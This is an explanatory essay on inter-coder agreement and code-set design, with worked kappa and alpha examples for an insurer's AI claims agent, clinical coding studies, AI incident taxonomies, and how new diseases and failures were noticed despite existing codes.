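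Suppose two coders each code 100 of the claims agent's denials using only two codes, "policy exclusion" and "insufficient evidence". Both choose "exclusion" for 84 denials and both choose "evidence" for 4. They split on the other 12, six each way. Raw agreement is 88%. Each coder has used "exclusion" 90 times and "evidence" 10 times. Two people picking codes at random in those proportions would both pick "exclusion" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both pick "evidence" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% of the denials by chance.

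Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

In a second batch the two reasons are equally common, and the coders again split on 12 denials:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose "exclusion" | 84 | 44 |
| Both chose "evidence" | 4 | 44 |
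| Split, each way | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Kappa is lower for the first batch because the coders often disagreed about when to use the rare code, "evidence". At least one of them chose it for 16 denials, and they agreed on only 4 of those. In the second batch, they agreed on 44 of 56 such denials.

In a Swedish trial, two coders rated whether each match between two code sets was complete or partial. They agreed on 89% of the ratings, but kappa was 0.49 because each coder rated well over four-fifths of the matches complete, which made chance agreement likely.

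Kappa's chance level is a somewhat artificial baseline, because no real coder picks codes at random. Kappa also depends on how common each code is, so it is risky to compare kappas from different collections of cases. The same two coders, with no change in skill, might score 0.33 in a month with few disputes over evidence and 0.76 in a month with many. If a study reports the counts as well as kappa, readers can see how common each code was.

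A low kappa is also more harmful for some uses than for others. In both batches the two coders reach identical totals, because the six disagreements in one direction cancel the six in the other, so a manager who needs only totals is unaffected. But a customer who receives the wrong reason for a denial is still misinformed, even if an opposite error in another customer's letter balances the totals.

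Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement that chance would produce. For the first batch that is 1 − 0.12/0.18, or about 0.34, nearly the same as kappa. Researchers often prefer alpha because it works with any number of coders, copes with missing codes and can give partial credit for near misses. (Fleiss' kappa, another relative, also handles more than two coders.)

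The threshold for good enough agreement is a matter of convention. On one common scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good". Krippendorff's convention is stricter, allowing firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

### How often clinical coders agree

In 2006 Chiang and colleagues asked three physicians to code 242 concepts from published eye-care cases in SNOMED CT, using two browsers (programs for searching the code set). All three chose exactly the same code for 44% of the concepts with one browser and 53% with the other, as Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues report in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (2018). The same physician also often chose a different code for the same concept when using the other browser.

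*Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems* compared five code sets for coding ophthalmology concepts. Complete agreement between coders ranged from 12% with LOINC, which is mainly for laboratory tests and other observations, to 44% with SNOMED CT. Low agreement may therefore reflect an unsuitable code set more than careless coders.

These percentages are much lower than the 88% in the insurance example, but the tasks are very different. SNOMED CT has more than 300,000 concepts, so two coders would almost never agree by chance, and correcting for chance would hardly change the result. With only two codes, chance accounts for most of the agreement.

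Professional coders may not do much better. In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent 319 questions and answers from rare-disease research forms to three commercial coding firms and found no significant agreement among them, even under a very loose definition of agreement. The firms could combine concepts, which gave them many ways to express the same thing.

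The European project ASSESS CT tested whether SNOMED CT could serve as a common terminology across the EU. *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues, 2019) describes how physicians and final-year medical students coded short clinical texts in six languages. At least two coders per language coded the same 20 texts. In the four languages with a SNOMED CT version to test, agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.40 for French to 0.64 for English. When the coders also had to agree on how well the codes covered the text, alpha fell to between 0.22 and 0.37. Other terminologies did not do significantly better, so the low agreement was not specific to SNOMED CT. The coders learned only from webinars and written guidelines, and the scoring gave no credit for choosing a closely related concept.

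Measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2023), two rheumatologists coded diagnoses from outpatient letters. Their codes matched exactly in 73% of cases. Counting codes up to two steps apart in the SNOMED CT hierarchy as matches raised the figure to 90%. A panel of clinicians judged 98% of the codes good or acceptable, so most of the disagreements were between two reasonable answers, though they would still be a nuisance for anyone searching for one exact code.

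Coarser categories have a similar effect. Physicians who coded Russian health records for *RuCCoD* (Nesterov, Sakhovskiy and colleagues, 2025) agreed on 50% of exact ICD-10 codes and on 74% of the broader groups. A doctor who picks the wrong code for a patient's conjunctivitis may still pick one in the right group. An insurer could publish totals at the level where its coders agree and keep the finer codes for internal searches.

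### Why coders disagree

For the English texts in ASSESS CT, Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues compared both coders' work with a reference prepared by two experts and sorted the differences by cause. They attributed 156 differences to "human issues", 38 to gaps in the guidelines, 22 to the structure of SNOMED CT, 22 to misleading synonyms and 9 to difficult language. The largest group combines carelessness, lack of medical knowledge and misread abbreviations. The researchers could not split it reliably because they had not interviewed the coders, so it is rather like a residual category, and the individual cases are more informative.

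Coders sometimes disagree because the source is unclear. In one text, a coder read the abbreviation "MVT qd" as a daily multivitamin, but the experts concluded from the rest of the text that it meant three cancer drugs given daily. An AI agent's trace may contain fewer private abbreviations, but it can be just as unclear about which of two problems decided a claim.

Other disagreements come from overlapping codes. SNOMED CT has one concept for malignant lymphoma as a disease and another for it as a tissue abnormality, and a note that mentions only "malignant lymphoma" fits both. In another case, one coder recorded a former smoker as "ex-smoker", while the other combined "smoker" with "in the past". Both are sensible, but it is hard to show that they are equivalent without a text definition for either.

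Search software can also determine which code a coder assigns. The concept "chronic intractable pain" did not appear in the project's browser unless the coder typed a wildcard character before "intractable pain". A coder who didn't know this would conclude that the concept was missing. *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018) reports that a tool suggesting codes raised agreement among six medical experts who coded 602 items. Part of such a gain may come from everyone accepting the first suggestion, which would raise agreement even if the suggestion were poor.

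Missing rules are perhaps the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. One note told staff to adjust an infusion according to blood pressure. The guidelines had no rule for this, so one coder recorded blood pressure as a clinical finding and the other as something that can be observed.

The Swedish trial shows that written rules can help coders agree more often. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007), a physician and a health informatics specialist independently matched 972 ICD-10 categories to SNOMED CT concepts. They divided the categories at random into three sets and wrote new rules after each of the first two. Agreement rose from 69% (223 of 323) in the first set to 78% (254 of 326) in the second and 83% (269 of 323) in the third. One early rule was to avoid certain SNOMED CT concepts derived from classifications,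 which were tempting because their wording often matched the ICD category exactly.

The rise is too large to be chance, but practice may explain part of it, since the same two people did all three rounds. They had also written the rules together, so a newcomer with only the written version might do worse. Rules also could not make every category clear. For the ICD chapter on reasons for contact with health services, agreement over the whole trial was 23%. One of its categories, for a person seeking an explanation of test results, could mean several things in SNOMED CT, which treats persons, patients and contacts with health care as separate concepts. When a category has no clear meaning, its maintainers need to redefine it or merge it with another.

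### How well AI systems assign ICD codes

AI coders remove some of these causes, such as typing errors and fatigue, but have their own weaknesses. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on discharge summaries from an American hospital, where a coder must choose from more than 70,000 codes. They scored each system with F1, which combines the share of its assigned codes that were correct with the share of all correct codes that it found, and has a maximum of 1.

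PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on records that human coders had coded, scored 0.656 on common codes but only 0.227 on rare ones, meaning those with at most 100 examples in its training data. CodeSeeker, a workflow in which a language model follows fixed steps using the official coding guidelines, scored 0.607 on common codes and 0.560 on rare ones when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement on rare codes makes sense, since a model that can read the reference books doesn't need to have seen many examples.

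Training a language model on coded records seems to help less. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) found that such training did not fully close the gap with PLM-ICD on the full list of codes, and that models still missed many rare codes.

CodeSeeker failed almost completely on injuries, with scores between 0.010 and 0.027. If a patient breaks a wrist falling off a ladder in the garden, the American rules call for a code for the fracture, others for the fall and often one for the place. The workflow's fixed search did not find these companion codes. Agents that could search the official indexes freely did better, but the best of them scored only 0.276 on rare codes, 0.363 on uncommon ones and 0.280 on common ones. Most of the codes the agents missed never appeared in their searches. A machine doesn't tire as a human coder does, but it can still omit a code if it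 fails to identify it as required. If an insurer's rules require an image-quality code for every denial based on a photograph, the form should probably ask for that code explicitly.

Developers have released much stronger models since Claude Opus 4.6, so these scores understate what is possible now. They are also hard to interpret because the test treats the hospital coders' codes as correct, even though some are for conditions the notes don't mention. A second human coder would not score 1 either, and without knowing what that person would score, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the AI's score and 1 is due to the AI.

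Assigning codes is far easier for an insurer with forty denial codes than for a hospital with 70,000 codes. But the insurer's rare codes may be the important ones, such as "denied because the agent could not read the document". A model that codes 95% of all denials correctly could still miscode nearly every one of those cases.

### How far people agree on codes for AI failures

Codes for AI failures have had far less testing than clinical ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, and the study measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 before they discussed their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning how the system or the people around it went wrong. Kappa was 0.58 for a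 yes-or-no flag on whether an incident could plausibly have led to a worse outcome.

Unsurprisingly, the coders agreed more on harms than on failure modes. In one incident, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The loss of liberty is plain from the report, but the failure could be the detector's error or the lack of any human check before the police responded. The code set allows only one primary failure mode, and the study lists the detector's error.

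Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on failure modes as provisional. With 150 incidents, the alpha of 0.67 could have fallen on either side of Krippendorff's lower threshold by chance. One of their main conclusions is that harms to children occur more often alongside deployment failures, governance failures and misuse than alongside model defects. This conclusion may be more reliable than the alpha suggests, because the coders had most trouble separating breaches of social norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. Confusing the two categories in either pair would not turn a failure of use or governance into a model defect.

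*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten categories of failure, such as neglecting contradictions in the group's reasoning, for systems in which several AI agents discuss a patient. Two clinical experts coded 360 logs with an average kappa of 0.76. In a separate test, three experts judged 400 cases with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.631, and an automated auditor reached a kappa of 0.730 against their majority vote. The auditor did best on failures visible in the set-up, such as giving an agent the wrong specialty for the question, and worse on whether the case file supported a statement.

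The auditor's kappa needs careful interpretation because the researchers balanced the 400 test cases instead of drawing them at random. For each failure, they took 20 cases that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found six failures among the 200 unflagged cases. Suppose those error rates held for a failure that the auditor flags in only 5% of cases, roughly the actual rate for neglected contradictions. In 1,000 cases, it would flag 50, 38 of them correctly, and miss about 29 failures among the other 950. Raw agreement would rise to 96%, but kappa would fall to about 0.63. The auditor would also miss more than 40% of the real failures, although the study reports that it catches 96.5%. Six misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation shows how much a balanced sample can overstate a coder's performance on rare events.

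The highest kappa comes from one of the smallest tests. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes and reports a kappa of 1.00. An outside engineer coded 20 incidents and matched Bajaj's label on all of them. Chance agreement was only 21%, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation. But if the true rate of agreement were 86%, 20 matches in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

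The choice of coders and cases is a bigger concern than the sample size. Bajaj designed the classes and supplied one of the two sets of labels. Bajaj also cites a related paper by the engineer and discloses the connection. The sample covered only five of the six classes, with an average of four incidents in each. In at least one borderline case, both coders chose the class that matched the cause named in the account of the incident. Coding is much easier when somebody has already investigated the failure and written down the cause, but an insurer's raw traces will rarely include such an explanation.

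AI models also disagree when they do the coding. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether answers complied with OpenAI's model specification, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Each model received the whole specification and chose "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the specification's principles differently.

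The researchers had written the scenarios to force hard choices between values, and everyday questions would presumably produce more agreement. Still, the failure rate depended heavily on how they combined the judges' votes. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five of its models failed the check 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough. Either number alone gives a very incomplete picture of how well the models follow the specification.

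### When coders agree on the wrong code

High agreement shows that coders apply a code set consistently, but not that they apply it correctly. In the English part of ASSESS CT, the two coders gave identical codes to 67 of the 231 phrases, but for 17 of those, a quarter, their coding differed from the experts' reference. Not all 17 were outright mistakes, because the experts had deliberately looked for more precise codes, but comparing only the two coders would have counted every one as a success.

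The problem is likely to be worse when both coders are AI models. Suppose two models each miscode 10 of 100 denials. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on about 81, so they will agree on 81 or slightly more. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on all 100 and kappa will be 1, even though 10 denials are miscoded. Kappa cannot correct for this because it subtracts only the agreement expected from how often each coder uses each code, not the agreement caused by shared misreadings.

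Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% in another, roughly double the baseline or more. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. An insurer that chose the most accurate models as coders would therefore also be choosing the ones whose remaining mistakes overlap most.

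Two other papers offer weaker evidence for the same point. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that asking a model several times, or asking a second company's model, will not reliably expose such mistakes.

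Checking whether a code is correct therefore requires a different method from adding another similar coder. Hospitals can use a panel of experts with access to the full chart. The insurer can create test claims in which it knows what should matter, for example by removing the plumber's remark about corrosion and running the agent again. If the agent now pays the claim, the remark was decisive, and a coder who attributed the original denial only to the photographs was wrong. These tests are slow to design, so they are best kept for codes that affect many customers or have serious consequences.

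### Testing a code set before relying on it

The insurer could test its list of denial reasons as follows.

1. Run a pilot. Two or three people code perhaps 50 real denials with a draft of the list and write down every case that made them hesitate. The pilot is for finding faults in the list, so its agreement figure doesn't matter much.
2. Have at least two coders work independently on a fresh sample, and keep their original answers. Discussion improves the final codes but spoils the measurement. In one nursing study that Vikström and colleagues cite, agreement was 58% at first, 68% after the correction of errors and 93% after the coders had talked.
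3. Sort the disagreements by the pair of codes involved, and write a rule for each common pair. For gradual leaks and poor maintenance, the rule might be to follow the clause that the denial letter quotes. If nobody can write a rule that works, merge the two codes.
4. Test again on cases that nobody has seen, with at least one coder who did not help to write the rules. If an AI model will do the routine coding, compare it with people at this stage, and repeat the comparison whenever the model or its instructions change.
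5. Report agreement for each code as well as overall, with the counts and the way the cases were chosen.

The last step is to calculate, for each code, the share of cases in which both coders used it, out of those in which at least one did. In the first batch of 100 denials, this share was 88% for "exclusion" (84 of 96) and 25% for "evidence" (4 of 16). The overall agreement of 88% doesn't show how rarely the coders agreed on "evidence".

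Rare codes also need more cases than a random sample will supply. If one denial in a hundred involves an unreadable document, a sample of 150 will contain one or two. A model can screen denials to find more candidates, but the sample must also include denials the model did not flag, or the insurer cannot tell what the model misses. The insurer then has to weight the results to match the real proportions before publishing a figure. If agreement on a rare code stays low, the insurer can still have a second person read every case that receives it, which is practical because there are so few.

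## Finding failures that no code describes

Coders can agree perfectly and still miss a kind of case that the designers of the code set never anticipated. Suppose plumbers start using an app that ends every invoice with the stock sentence "Regular maintenance can prevent leaks like this." The insurer's claims agent takes the sentence as evidence about the customer's own pipes and denies the claim, and the list of denial reasons has no code for this mistake.

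A careful coder may notice that nothing in the trace describes the state of the pipes and enter the residual code, "other". A hurried coder will probably enter "exclusion: poor maintenance", because the agent gave that reason. The case is hard to find under "other", where it sits among unrelated oddities, vague records and cases whose proper code the coder missed. It is even harder to find under the maintenance code, because the record looks complete and nobody has a reason to open it.

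Medicine has had both problems with new diseases and new drugs, and the way people noticed them is well documented.

### AIDS: a new disease under an old code

On 5 June 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published *Pneumocystis Pneumonia*, a short report on five young gay men treated for the same rare pneumonia at three Los Angeles hospitals. Two had died. The pneumonia occurred almost only in people with severely weakened immune systems, and these men had no apparent reason for theirs to be weak. They did not know each other. In an editorial note, the CDC suggested that some common exposure had damaged their immunity.

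All five cases fitted an existing code. The American version of ICD-9 listed pneumocystosis as 136.3, and a coder who entered it would have been right. But the code did not record that it was strange for these particular patients to have the disease. A sharp rise in 136.3 might eventually have drawn attention, but five cases spread over three hospitals and eight months would hardly have shown up in national figures.

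Doctors noticed the cases instead. According to *AIDS* (2011), a CDC history, the credit belongs to Michael Gottlieb and colleagues at two of the hospitals, who worked with a CDC field officer and published their report four months before the first journal article. They wrote it as case reports, the format that Jeong's M-CARE adapts for AI models.

Another warning came from requests for a drug. *In Memoriam* (Schultz and Bloch, 2016) describes the work of Sandy Ford, who handled doctors' requests for drugs that the CDC supplied. One was pentamidine, which the service stocked for rare imported cases of African sleeping sickness, according to Discover's *A Herald of the AIDS Epidemic*. It also worked against pneumocystis pneumonia. Ford noticed unusual requests for it and wrote a memo about them in late April 1981. She noticed the change without using diagnosis codes, because she handled these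 requests routinely and knew what normal ones looked like.

NCHS's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Mortality* explains that the national survey of hospital discharges counted AIDS cases under 279.19 in 1984 and 1985. That was a residual code for other defects of cellular immunity. American hospitals got dedicated codes on 1 October 1986, more than five years after the first report of the disease, and death statistics used them from the 1987 data onwards. The codes were an interim solution because ICD-10 was still five or six years away, according to CDC's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Infection Codes* (1987). CDC expected to revise them as knowledge grew, and it issued the first revision for January 1988, partly because the virus had a new name.

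### Fentanyl: many drugs in one category

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that came to dominate American overdose deaths, has no code of its own in ICD-10. It falls under T40.4, "other synthetic narcotics", together with the painkiller tramadol, a newer group of very strong opioids called nitazenes, and several other drugs. Someone who had only the codes could see that deaths in this group were rising but not which drug was responsible.

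But death certificates usually named the drug, and the National Center for Health Statistics had kept the doctors' and coroners' wording. *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths* (Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad, 2026) describes how the center's analysts search that wording. A program searches three parts of the certificate: the chain of causes, the other conditions that contributed, and the account of how the injury happened. The search terms include brand names, street names and misspellings, so "COCAIEN" counts as cocaine. The program also checks the context, since a phrase like "not drug related" mentions drugs without attributing the death to one. It then groups the terms that refer to the same drug or its close relatives.

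This method found 27,542 deaths involving fentanyl in 2017 and 73,944 in 2022. It also picked up newer drugs. Xylazine, an animal sedative, entered the fifteen most common drugs in 2021 and was fourth by 2023, with 6,096 deaths. Bromazolam, a sedative related to Valium, entered the list in 2023. When the analysts add a search term, they apply it to every year in the study, so even a drug they notice late has counts for the whole period.

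By 2017 fentanyl was so common that T40.4 tracked it reasonably well. Tramadol, in the same category, was involved in only 1,347 deaths that year. The code is much less useful for detecting a new drug. A thousand deaths from a nitazene would be a serious new problem, but in a category with more than 70,000 deaths they could look like an ordinary fluctuation.

Text search also has limits. It finds only drugs that somebody wrote down, usually ones that a laboratory had tested for. The share of overdose certificates that mentioned a specific drug or class of drugs rose from 88% in 2017 to 96% in 2023, so part of any increase in the deaths found for a drug may reflect better reporting. Keeping the text makes analysis possible, but somebody still has to decide to do it, and the published analyses have been slow. *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Fentanyl, 2011-2016* appeared in March 2019, more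 than two years after the last death it covered.

### COVID-19: codes reserved in advance

WHO declared the outbreak of a new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its classification committee met the next day, and within weeks the disease had a code, U07.1.

WHO could act this fast because ICD-10 already contained empty codes. The NHS's *Codes for special purposes*, which reproduces the relevant chapter, lists entries with no disease attached, such as "Emergency use of U07.8". Adding a code to thousands of hospital systems normally takes a long time, because each one has to be updated to accept it. The empty codes are meant to be in every system beforehand, so WHO only has to announce what one of them now means. It has used others for Zika and for lung disease caused by vaping.

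The emergency codes for COVID-19 separated two kinds of case that tend to get mixed up when a disease is new: those a laboratory had confirmed (U07.1) and those a doctor diagnosed when tests were inconclusive or unavailable (U07.2). WHO's *Emergency use ICD codes for COVID-19 disease outbreak* (2024) describes how the organization gradually activated further codes at the request of member states, including codes for lasting symptoms and adverse effects of vaccines. ICD-11 also reserves codes for emergencies, and six numbered ones are still empty in the January 2025 version shown in Find-A-Code's *International provisional assignment of new diseases of uncertain aetiology and emergency use* (2025).

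A reserved code is useful only if local rules allow people to use it. The American version of ICD-10 is updated on its own schedule. In February 2020, CDC planned to introduce the new coronavirus code with the regular autumn update (*New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus*, 2020). On 18 March, CDC moved the date forward by six months in a second notice, which called the off-cycle change "unprecedented". American hospitals therefore got the code two months after WHO's committee had met. Without emergency powers, they would have waited eight months.

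The emergency code also played no part in discovering the disease, because laboratories had identified the virus before WHO assigned the code. Even if ICD-9 had had a hundred empty codes, someone like Gottlieb or Ford would still have had to notice AIDS, although those codes could have saved several years afterwards.

### Garbage codes

Some codes are specific but still of little use. If a death certificate gives only "sepsis", the coder can record that accurately, but the sepsis might have followed malaria, diabetes or a car crash. Murray and Lopez called this "garbage coding" in 1996, according to *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*. A garbage code cannot or should not be used as the underlying cause of death. It may be too vague ("ill-defined cancer site"), a late stage of some other disease (heart failure) or not a cause of death at all (senility).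 The death of the 81-year-old patient with heart failure would have received a garbage code if her doctor had filled in only the top line of the certificate.

*Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) sorts these codes into four classes by how far they narrow down the cause. Sepsis is in the vaguest class because an infection, a chronic disease or an injury can lead to it. "Unspecified stroke" is in the most specific class because only three types of stroke are possible. The two vaguest classes make up 16.9% of the registered deaths in the paper's data. In 2015 their share ranged from 3.7% to 67.3% across countries and regions, so differences in the raw figures may reflect how doctors fill in certificates more than what people die of.

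Researchers deal with this by redistributing the deaths to plausible underlying causes. The preferred method uses certificates that list several conditions. In a simplified region with only two relevant causes, suppose analysts estimate from complete certificates that sepsis is involved in 30% of pneumonia deaths and 5% of diabetes deaths. If the region has 1,000 pneumonia deaths and 2,000 diabetes deaths, sepsis was involved in about 300 of the pneumonia deaths and 100 of the diabetes deaths. Researchers therefore assign three quarters of the deaths coded only as sepsis to pneumonia and one quarter to diabetes.

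That method fails for "unspecified stroke" because nobody writes both that term and the exact type of stroke on the same certificate. Analysts look at how the number of deaths from each exact type changes as the use of the vague code falls. They divide many other deaths in proportion among the possible causes.

The choice of method can greatly change the result. *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data* reassigned 25% of heart failure deaths to ischaemic heart disease, whereas an earlier method reassigned 100% of them for men over 50 in rich countries.

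Redistribution improves totals, but it can't identify new causes because it can move deaths only to causes already on the list. If an unknown disease were killing people through sepsis, redistribution would assign those deaths to pneumonia, diabetes and other listed causes, and the revised table would look better than the original. Similarly, if the insurer divided its vague denials, such as "policy conditions not met", among the specific reasons, its monthly report would be tidier, but it would lose the group of records most worth reading.

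### How much AI code sets leave out

Sidhu and colleagues claim that a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". They did not recode any incidents to test this. They use the claim to illustrate the open problem of how to keep categories meaningful without revising them so often that the figures stop being comparable.

The argument is plausible, but the result would depend on the old list. If that list had an entry for "neural network", coders could put nearly every language model there. Hardly anything would then fall under "other", but the taxonomy would be just as uninformative. So maintainers can't conclude from a small residual category that the other codes fit, and they may miss a problem that a large one would have revealed.

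A residual category can also look smaller than it is. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents from systems with several AI components into five groups, such as retrieval and tool use. Each group has its own "other" line, which holds about 3% of all incidents. Together they hold about 16%, or 24 incidents. The study included only incidents with a documented root cause, which left out unexplained failures, so the share that fits no named category is probably higher in practice.

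*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extended an earlier taxonomy of the measures people took after AI incidents, rather than of the failures themselves. Of the 23,994 labels assigned, 9,629 (40%) belonged to subcategories that the earlier taxonomy lacked. Under the old list, those measures would have gone into a residual category or an approximate match. The exact share is uncertain because a language model did the initial labelling and the researchers checked only 300 texts by hand.

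Some newer projects try to avoid putting incidents into categories that don't fit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) links incidents to a list of security problems in AI agents from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and marks the incidents that the list doesn't cover. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope", and treats "out of scope" as a correct answer for an incident involving, say, a surveillance drone. It also groups separately the cases on which the three models could not agree. Those cases are a sensible place to look for new kinds of failure, because coders often choose different categories when none fits. They won't reveal failures that all three models misclassify in the same way.

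(The EU's records of content moderation decisions have a residual category as well.)

### Who notices failures in AI services

Automatic monitors have much the same weakness as codes, since somebody has to decide beforehand what they should look for. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's own incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found that engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

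This is good evidence that monitoring was immature, but weaker evidence about bad AI decisions. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents studied in depth involved invalid output. The rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. The data also end in early 2024, so today's share may be quite different.

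The invalid outputs are the closest match to the insurer's problem. In those incidents the service returned a bad answer without an error, and users often had to report it. One monitor that Chen and colleagues show raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. A denial based on a stock sentence would not count as a failed call, however many customers received one. The 38.3% is also a share of only the incidents that a monitor or a person noticed.

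Making monitors more sensitive produces more false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors reported, compared with 3.8% for other services. Engineers had to investigate these false alarms, which delayed their work on real incidents.

People affected by a failure can also find it hard to recognize. A customer who gets a wrong denial sees only one letter and cannot know that nineteen others cite the same sentence. Industries with long experience of serious accidents collect reports of near misses as well as harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system like this for AI. For the insurer, a near miss would be a wrong denial that a claims handler corrected before the letter went out.

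### An alarm that stays silent

Suppose the agent produces 10,000 records a month and coders normally put 3% of them, or 300, under "other". Then the stock sentence starts affecting 0.2% of claims, or 20 a month. If coders put all 20 under "other", the category grows to 320 records, or 3.2%.

The residual share varies by chance from month to month. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

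√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0017, or 0.17 percentage points.

A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard errors above normal, which here is about 3.5%, so a rise to 3.2% will usually not trigger it. With a threshold of one standard error, the alarm would go off slightly more often than not, but it would also go off in about one ordinary month in six. If the insurer instead kept the three-standard-error threshold and pooled seven months of data, the alarm would have roughly an even chance of going off, but by then the agent would have wrongly denied 140 claims.

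Reading is far more effective. Of the 320 residual records, 300 are ordinary oddities and 20 contain the new failure. If a person reads 50 different records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one with the new failure is about 97%. On average the reader will find three, and the same odd sentence is much easier to recognize as a pattern in three invoices than in just one.

If the coders file the 20 cases under "poor maintenance" instead, the residual category doesn't change, and reading it won't reveal them. The reader would have to sample from all 10,000 records, and a random sample of 50 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the 20.

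| Monthly check | Chance of catching it if filed under "other" | Chance if filed under an ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the residual share exceeds 3.5% | about 4% | almost none |
| Reading 50 residual records | about 96% | none |
| Reading 50 records from the whole month | about 10% | about 10% |
| Reading 1,500 records from the whole month | about 96% | about 96% |

Even these figures for ordinary codes are optimistic, because the reader has to open the case and also recognize it as a failure. A single denial for poor maintenance looks fine at first if the invoice includes a sentence about maintenance.

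A language model can narrow the search by reading all 10,000 traces each month and flagging those in which the code leaves out something important. At the token price assumed earlier, this costs about $50. Suppose the model finds only half of the new cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would then flag about 210 records, including 10 new cases, and a person who read 50 of those records would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one new case. The least certain assumption is that the model finds half. If it also takes the stock sentence as evidence of neglect, it may find none, so the insurer should not let it replace the random sample entirely.

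### A procedure, and what it costs

The insurer needs to keep the free text and raw traces behind the codes so it can reread them. It should also split "other" into three codes: no code fits, not enough information, and outside the purpose of the list. Only the first is a direct sign that the list is missing a code. Whoever chooses "no code fits" should add a sentence describing the case, which makes the monthly reading faster.

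Each month, a person who knows the business well then reads perhaps 50 records that no code fits and 50 from the ordinary codes. Part of the second sample should be random. The rest can be denials that are more likely to have been forced into a code that doesn't fit, such as those a model flagged, coders disagreed on, a handler overruled or customers appealed. Appeals are probably the insurer's closest equivalent to Sandy Ford's drug requests, because they reach it by a route that doesn't depend on the codes.

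When the reader finds a pattern, the insurer needs a code for it. It can reserve ten empty codes in its software and let a named person activate one the same day, with a working definition, an example and a review date. Cimino's rule that an identifier should carry no meaning is especially useful here, because a provisional name may change. WHO first titled U07.1 "2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease" and kept the code when it changed the name. Coders, or a model, can then go back through the stored traces and apply the new code to earlier months, as the analysts did with new drug names. At the review date, the insurer makes the code permanent, merges it with another or drops it. Without this review, provisional codes pile up into a second, disorderly list.

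Reading 100 records a month is manageable, taking about 17 hours at ten minutes each. If each wrongly denied claim were worth €1,000, the stock sentence would cost customers €20,000 a month until someone noticed. Reading 1,500 random records would take 250 hours a month, more than one full-time job, which most insurers would find hard to justify.

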